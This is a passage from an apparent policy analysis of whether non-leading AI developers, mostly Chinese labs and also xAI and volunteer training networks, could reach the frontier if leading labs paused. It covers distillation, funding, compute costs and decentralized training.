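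China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. That doesn't amount to a denial that the alleged distillation happened. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) adds evidence from outside the competing labs, reporting that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs.

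The evidence that followers distil on a large scale is strong. The evidence that they would be helpless without it is not.

### What happened when the labs restricted access

Anthropic has made distillation harder in 2026. It now shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, blocks requests that look like part of a distillation campaign, and makes suspicious accounts verify their identity. With Fable 5.1 it added further protection for the reasoning.

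Z.ai's behaviour before the release of GLM-5.3 shows how such measures can both work and fall short. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to extract Fable's skills in cyberattack and defence, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and the top model of another American lab. GLM-5.3 then reached roughly the cyber ability of Mythos Preview. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. So Z.ai could reach that level without distilling the strongest model, but it apparently still had help from a strong one. If all the leading labs restricted access together, a developer blocked from one model couldn't switch to a less protected one.

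Moonshot's results cast more doubt on whether these restrictions are decisive. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, the model with the added protection, on a public index after 64 days. K3 had taken a month longer to match its own target. The new protection caused no obvious delay, though Moonshot may have learned from other models or from data it already had.

Signs of a delay among Chinese developers appeared in late November. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Z.ai has postponed its flagship GLM-5.5 and that DeepSeek's next model is also late. The article attributes this both to the leading labs' defences against distillation and to new American rules that restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Because the two arrived together, it's unclear how much each contributed to the delays. The Business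 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That forecast is about losing access to chips, which a pause by the leading labs wouldn't cause.

### Help that would continue during a pause

Followers could keep using much of what they now get from the leaders. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes distillation, smuggled chips, spying, returning researchers, and reinforcement learning environments that Chinese labs buy. Most of these don't depend on the leaders advancing. During a pause, companies could keep selling these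 environments, and smuggled chips would work just as well.

A pause could increase the flow of people from the leaders to their followers. A researcher whose job is to make models more capable has less to do at a lab that has stopped, and Meta, xAI or a new start-up could offer the same work at a similar salary. People who left would take with them knowledge of unreleased models, which followers could not get through distillation. It is unclear how many would leave. More than a thousand lab employees signed the pacing letter, so many of them might accept a pause, and the halts so far have been too short to give anyone much reason to resign.

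Followers also use AI models as research assistants. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study new architectures, that Z.ai used it to filter data and judge outputs, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Unlike distillation, this help stays useful as the follower's model approaches the leader's, because researchers can use a good assistant to investigate questions that neither they nor the model can answer yet.

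At present the leaders benefit most from AI research assistants, since they have the best models and the chips to run many copies. Epoch expects this to widen their lead over the next few years. A pause would reverse the advantage, at least in capabilities research, because the leaders would stop using their assistants to build stronger models while followers carried on with public ones. If a government made the leaders withdraw their public models too, followers would still have their own open-weight models, which were only a few months behind.

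### How to measure dependence

How quickly a follower would catch up depends on what share of its progress would disappear if the leaders stopped. If half would disappear, the follower would take twice as long to reach the leaders' level as it would at its current pace. *America First* includes the researcher Gavin Leech's rough attempt to divide K3's capabilities by source, but calls the whole exercise speculation and asks for a proper measure.

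The most direct way to measure how much followers gain from the leaders' models would be to train two copies of a model with the same compute, one with data from the leaders' models and one without, and compare them on unpublished tests of long tasks. Followers have probably run such comparisons privately, but a company accused of training on leaders' outputs has little reason to publish the results. An American university or government institute could run the experiment with an open-weight base model, provided that the base model had not itself learned from the leaders' outputs, which is hard to guarantee because the web is full of text written by chatbots.

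Tracing where ideas come from would help with the other two routes. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. That share is probably too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. The other twelve did not all come from leading labs. A better count would separate the leading labs from universities and other followers, weight each innovation by how much compute it saved, and include post-training.

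The November delays could also be informative if the two possible causes affected followers differently. The data-centre rules would hardly affect followers that use chips inside China, but others rely on computing abroad. If both groups slowed equally after the labs tightened access, distillation would be the more likely cause, whereas if only those relying on computing abroad slowed, the more likely cause would be chips.

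The best test may already have begun, since Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. If OpenAI and Google did the same for six months or more, the best public model available for distillation would stop improving. Followers that depend on distillation should then cluster just below that model's level, while those that can advance by themselves should pass it and solve tasks that no public closed model can.

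## Which companies outside the leading labs have come close to the frontier?

Three Chinese start-ups, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, have done the most to make the frontier look reachable. Several American and European companies have had at least as much money, with mixed results.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and built a near-frontier model in under two years. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for the work, and Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek had little or no direct state support before its V3 model attracted attention in December 2024. Cloutier and colleagues report that V3 scored 94.1 on a composite of four benchmarks from that period, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, scored 95.5.

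DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Nvidia then suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, partly because many investors believed that R1 had cost only about $6 million to train.

That figure is plausible for a single training run, but not for the whole project. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modern chip running at 40% of its peak does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so

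4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. DeepSeek published almost the same figure for V3's final run, which took 2,048 chips about two months, and noted that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for about a tenth to a quarter of research spending on compute. If DeepSeek was similar, its research compute cost roughly $25 million to $60 million. That excludes salaries, and DeepSeek credits roughly 200 people in its R1 paper. Epoch AI also considers many of the claims about R1's low cost overstated.

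R1 wasn't clearly cheap to use, either. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones on both cost and performance. On Cloutier and colleagues' reasoning benchmarks, R1 was about 12 points behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, and DeepSeek didn't close that gap until it released an updated version in May 2025.

V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was further behind. CAISI put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The tests covered five subject areas, and V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, Digital Today reports. CAISI's tests are harder to prepare for than the public benchmarks that made R1 look so close, so DeepSeek's gap may have grown less than the two lags suggest.

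The technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were leading backers of DeepSeek's first outside funding round in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October, according to The Information. The two rounds totaled about $23 billion, less than half of what OpenAI committed to compute for 2026. A hedge fund could pay for R1, but keeping up two years later seems to require some of China's biggest investors.

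### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 after doing AI research at Carnegie Mellon University. Its K2 model, released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for R1. A reasoning version followed in November, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

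Kimi K3, from July 2026, is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as it used for K2, pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP, or a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. With three times as many tokens, pretraining would still have taken well under a tenth of the Grok 4 estimate. Post-training would add to either figure.

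Moonshot tested its model K3 on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot acknowledged in its launch post that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall and was noticeably less pleasant to use.

The choice of tests probably helped K3. Scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tests measure vision or agent skills, and none covers hacking, biology, serious mathematics or very long documents. Outside testers tested some of those areas.

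| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, rated by people (The Decoder) | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Office work by agents (Artificial Analysis) | 1,543 | 1,574 (Fable 5) |
| Hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (The Decoder) | 39% | close to 90% for some |
| Simulated network attack, steps completed out of 32 (UK AISI and CAISI) | 17 | 28.5 |
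| Attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine that let the attacker run any code, out of 41 (UK AISI and CAISI) | 0 | 20 |

K3 was at the frontier for building web pages and close to it for office tasks, but far behind in hard mathematics and hacking. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the best American models.

Combined scores depend on how they weight these skills. Using results from Epoch AI and Moonshot, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3 (90% confidence interval 153.9 to 158.2), which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. The same method gives a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the score.

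Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and always by at least four. K3's lag on the ECI is at the short end of that range, and Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, notes that K3's preliminary score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. This record doesn't support the claim in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3 ended the American lead.

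K3 was not especially cheap either. Axios reported that it cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, but K3 cost more when Artificial Analysis ran both on its office tasks. It also took nearly an hour per task on average. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3's launch with R1's because Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute.

Three months later, in October, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further post-training. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 13% to 67%, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose only from 47% to 52%. The improvement was mostly in carrying out long tasks, which developers usually train through reinforcement learning.

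K3 also draws on work from outside Moonshot. It contains a version of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, and Moonshot trained it with an extension of Muon, a published optimizer. American labs have also accused Moonshot of distillation. Late in development, an early version of K3 itself did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's arithmetic on a chip.

### Z.ai

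Z.ai began as a spin-out from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its investors include Alibaba, Tencent and state entities, so it has had closer ties to the government than DeepSeek did when it built V3.

Lambert described GLM 5 as the leading open-weight model in February 2026. GLM-5.2 followed in June and GLM-5.3 by August. GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind the frontier at release, even on the test where it lagged most.

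Z.ai did this with very little compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Z.ai has still gained about 16 ECI points a year on scaling01's trend lines, compared with 14 each for OpenAI and Moonshot, and 25 for Anthropic. Each slope is based on only a few models, so the difference between 14 and 16 means little. Tang Jie, one of Z.ai's leaders, has said, however, that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening.

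### Companies with more money and mixed results

A list of only DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai would make catching up look easier than it is.

Meta came closer to the frontier than any other company outside the leading labs, then fell back. In 2023, its Llama 2 scored 39.9 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite for that period, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A year later, Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on the ECI, but Llama 4 disappointed developers when it was released in spring 2025. Meta had far more money and chips than DeepSeek throughout, so resources alone don't explain which companies keep up.

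Meta's policy on publishing weights has changed too. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" that openness protects users' privacy, exposes models to more scrutiny and lets outside developers improve Meta's own models. Epoch AI recounts that within two years Meta had reportedly discussed dropping the largest open-weight Llama 4 model in favour of a closed one, and planned to keep its next generation closed. Meta then said that it would "eventually" offer open versions.

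By October 2026, Meta was close to the frontier again. Its Muse Wonder model scored 1,857 on an independent test of office work, between Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,846. Meta charged the same price as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, which was twice the price of K3.1 Pro.

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by former Meta and Google researchers, was an early leader in open-weight models. Its Mixtral model, released in December 2023, raised hopes that open models would soon match GPT-4. Two years later, Mistral Large 3 was almost level with the best Chinese open models in a ranking based on people's preferences, with 1,429 points to 1,438 for Moonshot's K2 Thinking. But it scored only 40 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, against 66 for K2 Thinking. K2 Thinking scored higher partly because it is a reasoning model and Mistral Large 3 is not.

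Thinking Machines is one of two American start-ups that raised billions before they had much to show. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the company in 2025 and raised about $2 billion that summer, more than 350 times the cost of V3's final training run. The company has since released a model called Inkling, but Amazon had the leading American open-weight model at the start of December 2026.

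Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion the following year. It has released so little that outsiders can't use public benchmarks to compare its models with those of the leading labs. It could be years behind or further ahead than outsiders know, and a government that monitored only released models would overlook it.

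### What the near-frontier companies share

All three Chinese start-ups had access to a great deal of money by ordinary standards, though much less than the leading labs. R1 had the smallest budget, but its developer was still backed by a successful hedge fund.

These companies also use their compute carefully. Their best-known models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. R1 uses about 5.5% of its parameters for each token and K3 about 3.7%. Meinhardt and colleagues add that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each concentrate on a single flagship model because they lack the computing power to maintain many, while Alibaba has enough for a whole family of models.

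They build on one another's research too, as K3's use of DeepSeek's attention method shows.

In the second half of 2026, roughly eight companies outside the leading labs had a model within about nine months of the frontier on some broad measure: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, Xiaomi, Meta, Amazon and xAI. A looser standard would add MiniMax and Mistral. If each of the eight independently had a 90% chance of joining a voluntary slowdown, the chance of all eight joining would be only 43% (0.9⁸).

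This group could shrink even without a slowdown. Users adopt only a few of the many open models, and Lambert expects the competition to push smaller developers towards niche products or other kinds of business.

### How they pay for it

None of the three Chinese start-ups grew on revenue alone. Their valuations have risen greatly, according to figures for December 2025 from Meinhardt and colleagues and for September 2026 from China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

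| Company | Main sources of money | Value in December 2025 | Value in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer and its founder, then technology companies and state-backed investors | about $15 billion | about $74 billion |
| Z.ai | Technology companies and state entities, then the stock market | $5.6 billion | $66 billion |
| Moonshot | Technology companies and venture capital, plus sales | $4 billion | $50 billion |

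(The early figure for DeepSeek is speculative. Estimates at the time ran from $1 billion to $150 billion.)

Moonshot is the clearest example of how much depends on investors' expectations. Its annual recurring revenue (current subscription income projected over a year) reached $300 million in June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*). A $50 billion valuation is about 170 times that. In May the company raised over $2 billion from backers including the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned operator China Mobile. That sum would cover less than three weeks of Anthropic's recent spending on compute. In July Moonshot was closing one funding round and already arranging another, even though open-weight AI was losing money (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*). It plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027 (Kitson, 2026,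 *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*).

Meta, Amazon and Alibaba can pay for AI with revenue from advertising, retail or cloud computing, so they could continue for years without new investors. Mistral, Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and Moonshot depend on outside investors.

### Would they keep going if the leaders slowed?

For most of these companies, a slowdown by the leaders would increase the reward for continuing. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since May 2025, which is over 200 times Moonshot's total in June. If Anthropic's best model stopped improving, Moonshot's would compare better with it at every release, and Moonshot could win some of that revenue. Investors who had backed a company as a fast follower might start to see it as a future leader.

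Stopping would hurt Moonshot in particular. It is valued at 170 times its revenue and is about to go public, so it has to persuade shareholders that its models will keep improving. DeepSeek's founder has a different reason to continue, because he is more interested in capability than in revenue.

A slowdown could also make it harder for the followers to raise money. If the leaders stopped after a serious accident, investors might expect regulators to restrict the followers next. To grow, the followers also need chips to serve customers, and demand for K3 was already straining Moonshot's supply in September.

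Some followers might also see no need to go beyond the frontier. Epoch AI points out that Chinese developers may be competing on price rather than trying to build the most capable model. A company selling cheap models for customer service has little commercial reason to spend a billion dollars on surpassing the leaders. Commercial motives therefore seem very likely to bring most of the eight up to a paused frontier, but perhaps only three or four past it.

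Moonshot has shown restraint on one narrow risk. In July, British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot deliberately limited its next model's ability to carry them out, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). K3.1 Pro still scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's index of cyber skills, up from 41% for K3. A developer also gives up much less by making a product safer to sell than by delaying it.

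### Would they keep publishing weights?

Publishing weights makes the most sense for a company that is behind. It attracts attention, saves scarce chips, and earns credibility with researchers. Developers then hope to sell something else. Alibaba, for example, rents cloud computing to companies that build on its Qwen models, and DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on the premises of public-sector clients in China. Meinhardt and colleagues are uncertain whether these strategies are viable in the long term.

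However, a developer that publishes its model gives up the most direct way of charging for it. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, and a developer doesn't automatically earn anything when such a host runs its open model. Moonshot has been trying to get a share of the money hosts make from its models. In September it was negotiating for a share of revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google in return for letting them host Kimi, and it released K3 under its own licence rather than a standard open-source one, as SemiAnalysis records.

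A follower that caught up with paused leaders would have less reason to publish its weights. It would no longer need to give them away to attract attention, and exclusive access to one of the world's best models would be worth far more than to the tenth best. Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after launch and K3.1 Pro's after twelve. As a first step away from open release, it could wait six months next time.

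Developers have only loosely followed the pattern of closing their models as they catch up with the frontier. Alibaba has recently shown signs of moving towards closed releases, as one would expect of a successful developer. But Meta turned away from open weights after Llama 4 had fallen behind the frontier. The Chinese search company Baidu openly released its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, citing DeepSeek as a motive, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models.

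Baidu's reversal shows how one company that publishes its weights can push others to do the same. If DeepSeek gives away a model that is nearly as good as Moonshot's, Moonshot can't charge much for its own, even if it keeps the weights closed. Companies would probably keep publishing weights near the frontier, perhaps after longer delays, as long as one capable company preferred influence to revenue. DeepSeek is the most likely candidate, given its founder's priorities.

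## Could a wealthy person or a volunteer network train a frontier model?

No wealthy person or volunteer network has yet trained a frontier model unaided. Elon Musk has come nearest, with a great deal of help. The companies that have come close to the frontier mostly used investors' money or profits from an older business. Someone rich enough might not need investors, and a volunteer network might not need much money if it were large enough.

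### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed the open letter asking for a pause. Less than two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 with more compute than any previously known model. Its successor, Grok 4, still has the most training compute of any known model.

Musk's fortune paid for only part of this. xAI also raised billions from outside investors, and in February 2026 it merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. According to *SpaceX S1 analysis*, SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while the AI business lost $6.4 billion. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that by the end of March 2026 SpaceX owed $29.1 billion and had used almost $9 billion of its cash in three months. SpaceX went public in June, after seeking roughly $75 billion from new shareholders, according to Particle News' *SpaceX S-1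 centers IPO on AI ambitions*.

The table shows how fast the spending grew. The 2025 figures come from *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Morningstar, Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026), and Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

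| Period | AI revenue | Capital spending on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $12.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $7.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | $15.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $7.6 billion | at most $19.6 billion |

(The last spending figure covers all of SpaceX. The revenue includes advertising on the social network X and, more recently, rent from other AI companies.)

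From the start of 2025 to June 2026, the business spent about $36 billion on AI hardware and buildings and took in less than $7 billion. Much of the money went to Colossus, a campus in Memphis. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the campus has 670,000 AI chips, draws 1.29 gigawatts and cost $48.7 billion.

None of this has put xAI in the lead. In late September Musk set a target of joining the industry's leaders within six months (IT之家, 2026, *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先*). By November xAI's Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users, but Musk called the cost of serving them "unsustainably high" compared with revenue (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). Later that month he warned that renting out SpaceX's chips might be more profitable than developing new AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Udinmwen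 puts this rent at more than half of SpaceX's income, which looks too high because the whole AI segment, including Grok, X and the coding tool Cursor, brought in 52% of revenue last quarter.

Musk has also said he supports slowing down. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that Musk replied "Dario is right" when Amodei published his September essay. He announced the six-month target 13 days later. The two statements are compatible if pacing applies only to whoever is in front, and most developers who are behind would probably prefer that reading.

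SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google, which are ahead of it in AI. If they slowed down and cancelled their leases, SpaceX would get a very large cluster back and have a good reason to use it for Grok. Anthropic and Google could avoid this by continuing to rent the chips for safety research, at considerable expense.

### What a fortune can buy

Axios reported before the flotation that it could make Musk the world's first trillionaire. For comparison, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The table shows how long a fortune would last if its owner could turn all of it into cash, both with costs fixed at $50 billion a year and with costs tripling every year from that level.

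| Fortune | Cost stays at $50 billion a year | Cost triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| $100 billion | 2 years | 1 year 4 months |
| $200 billion | 4 years | 2 years |
| $1 trillion | 20 years | 3 years 3 months |

If costs keep tripling, even a trillionaire would run out of money in a little over three years. A pause would help a rich follower most, because the second column would no longer apply.

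These figures overstate what a private project has to spend, since it could skip the cost of serving customers. Excluding that cost, Anthropic spent about $7 billion in 2025. A project that copies the leaders can spend far less. At Z.ai's 2025 rate of spending, $1 billion would last about 19 months. Any billionaire with enough cash could therefore attempt a project on Z.ai's scale, though very few people could afford to compete with OpenAI.

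Raising the cash is difficult because the largest fortunes consist mostly of shares in one or two companies. Gerut reports that an agreement Musk signed before SpaceX went public bars him from selling any of his shares in it until 2027. An owner who is free to sell still pays tax on the gain, and selling tens of billions of dollars' worth at once would push the price down. Owners can borrow against their shares instead, but lenders advance only part of the shares' value and can demand repayment if the price falls.

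Control of a company can be more useful to a project like this than personal wealth. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an IPO filing, says that Musk can elect the whole board for as long as he holds most of the votes. Analysts expect SpaceX to spend about $70 billion on capital investments in 2026, and Musk can direct a large part of that towards AI without selling any shares. But SpaceX now has outside shareholders and lenders who want a return, and leasing chips to Anthropic may give them a better one than Grok does.

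DeepSeek's history is similar on a smaller scale. Its founder's hedge fund paid for the early models, but by October 2026 DeepSeek had raised billions from outside investors. In both cases, the founder's money was enough to start a serious lab, and outside investment kept it near the frontier.

### Chips, power, staff and secrecy

A rich person also has to find the hardware, and how much they need depends on whether they want to match the size of a frontier training run or a follower's. The next table compares Grok 4 with Kimi K3, using the rough estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP for K3's pretraining. It assumes a 100-day run on modern chips at 40% of their peak speed, with Colossus's average power use of 1.9 kilowatts per chip.

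| | Grok 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chips needed | 145,000 | 2,900 |
| Power | 280 megawatts | 6 megawatts |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | $700 million | $14 million |

Experiments would multiply both rents several times over, but the gap between the columns matters most. An order of 2,900 chips is ordinary for a cloud provider, while anyone buying 145,000 has to compete with the largest companies in the world. SpaceX told investors that it had no long-term contracts for chips, as Particle News notes, and plans to manufacture its own. Musk has warned that global chip production isn't growing fast enough to meet demand for AI, according to Space Daily. A newcomer with cash would still have to wait behind customers that have been ordering for years.

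Power follows the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* compares the biggest planned data centres to aluminium smelters that draw 1.2 to 1.6 gigawatts, among the most power-intensive facilities in the world. A utility would notice anyone building a data centre on that scale, but a six-megawatt load would fit inside an existing one.

The number of staff needed is a bigger obstacle than their pay. A team of 200, about as many as DeepSeek credited for R1, would cost $70 million a year at the leading labs' early-career salaries, which is little to a billionaire. Senior researchers cost much more, though, and Thinking Machines failed to reach the frontier even with a famous founder and $2 billion. A team of that size would also find it hard to keep its employer secret.

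A wealthy person could probably fund a project the size of Moonshot's in near secrecy, but one the size of xAI's would be conspicuous. In a long pause this difference would matter less, because the compute needed to match a fixed frontier falls every year, and a project of Moonshot's size would eventually be enough to catch up.

### Training over the internet

Volunteers may together own plenty of chips, but ordinary training methods can't use chips that are connected only by the internet.

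In ordinary training, each chip processes its share of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, a set of proposed changes to the model's weights. The chips then average their gradients and update the weights, so they all start the next batch with identical copies of the model. Chips in a large data centre exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

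Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if people tried this at home. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and training it took about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per number, sending one gradient out and receiving the average back over a 60-megabit connection takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

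Repeating that for every update would take about 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, gets around this by having the computers communicate less often. Each participant, or node, trains its own full copy of the model for many steps. The nodes then share the total changes in their weights, average them, and start the next round. The researchers found that nodes could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication by a factor of 500.

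DiLoCo works less well as more nodes join, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Going from one node to eight hurts performance as much as losing a third of the compute, so training an equally good model takes 1.5 times as much compute. If each further eightfold increase multiplied the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much as a data centre (10,000 ≈ 8^4.4, and 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6). Nobody has tested DiLoCo at anything like that size.

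Developers can also shrink each message. Covenant AI's method, SparseLoCo, keeps only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. It spends 2 bits on the value of each and 12 bits on its position, compared with 32 bits for every number in a full gradient:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times smaller.

Each node stores the changes left out of a message and adds them to its next one, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

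A home computer still can't hold a large model in memory. Pluralis Research therefore divides the model itself, so that each participant runs only a few layers and passes the results on. Communication gets easier relative to computation as models grow, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the size of the messages between them but quadruples the arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning is easier to do over the internet than pretraining. Much of the work is having the model attempt problems, which separate computers can do using slightly out-of-date weights, sending back only the text. Prime Intellect, a distributed-training start-up, used more than 800 nodes in this way to post-train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the base model came from Alibaba, and Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a data centre.

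### The largest runs so far

The table lists four pretraining runs that show what these methods have achieved. The compute figures come from the usual rule of thumb, and the last column compares them with Grok 4's training compute.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times as much |
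| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times as much |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run. Each participant trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B used a little over half of Llama 2's training compute. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and it wasn't a frontier model even then, so Covenant-72B was around three years behind in capability.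 Consilience scored 24.2% on the same exam, no better than guessing, although Nous had not finished training it.

Anyone could join Covenant's run without permission, so some participants might cheat. A program called Gauntlet tested samples of the submitted updates to see whether they made the model better at predicting text. To catch people who copied someone else's work, it also checked whether an update helped more on the data assigned to the participant who submitted it than on other data. A blockchain system paid the honest contributors.

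Each participant in the run needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an average of only 17 participants contributed at any one time. The run is therefore better evidence that small data centres can cooperate to train a model than that hobbyists can.

Pluralis came closer to the popular idea of volunteers pooling their computers. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 nodes, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained its model in 40 days while people joined and left. The network was 63% as efficient as a data centre with H100 chips. No participant ever had the complete weights, which might one day let contributors charge for a model together instead of giving it away. Using such ordinary hardware limited the run to about a twentieth of Covenant's compute.

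The comparison with Grok 4 is also out of date. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and if the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, today's are about ten times bigger. The best internet run would then be closer to 10,000 times smaller than today's largest.

### How far could these networks grow?

Epoch AI finds that the largest internet runs have grown about 20× a year since 2020, compared with 5× for the frontier. The time a network would need to catch up is

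*t* = ln(gap) / ln(network's growth ÷ frontier's growth).

With a 1,000-fold gap, the network would take about five years to catch up if the frontier keeps growing. Epoch AI starts from a slightly larger gap and gets five and a half years, or mid-2031. If the frontier stopped, the same network would need 2.3 years, or about three if the gap is 10,000-fold. These figures count only raw compute, so they leave out better algorithms, which would shorten the wait, and the inefficiency of training over the internet, which would lengthen it.

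Twentyfold growth is easy to sustain from a tiny base but becomes very hard as the base grows. Epoch AI looks at two earlier networks to see where the growth might end.

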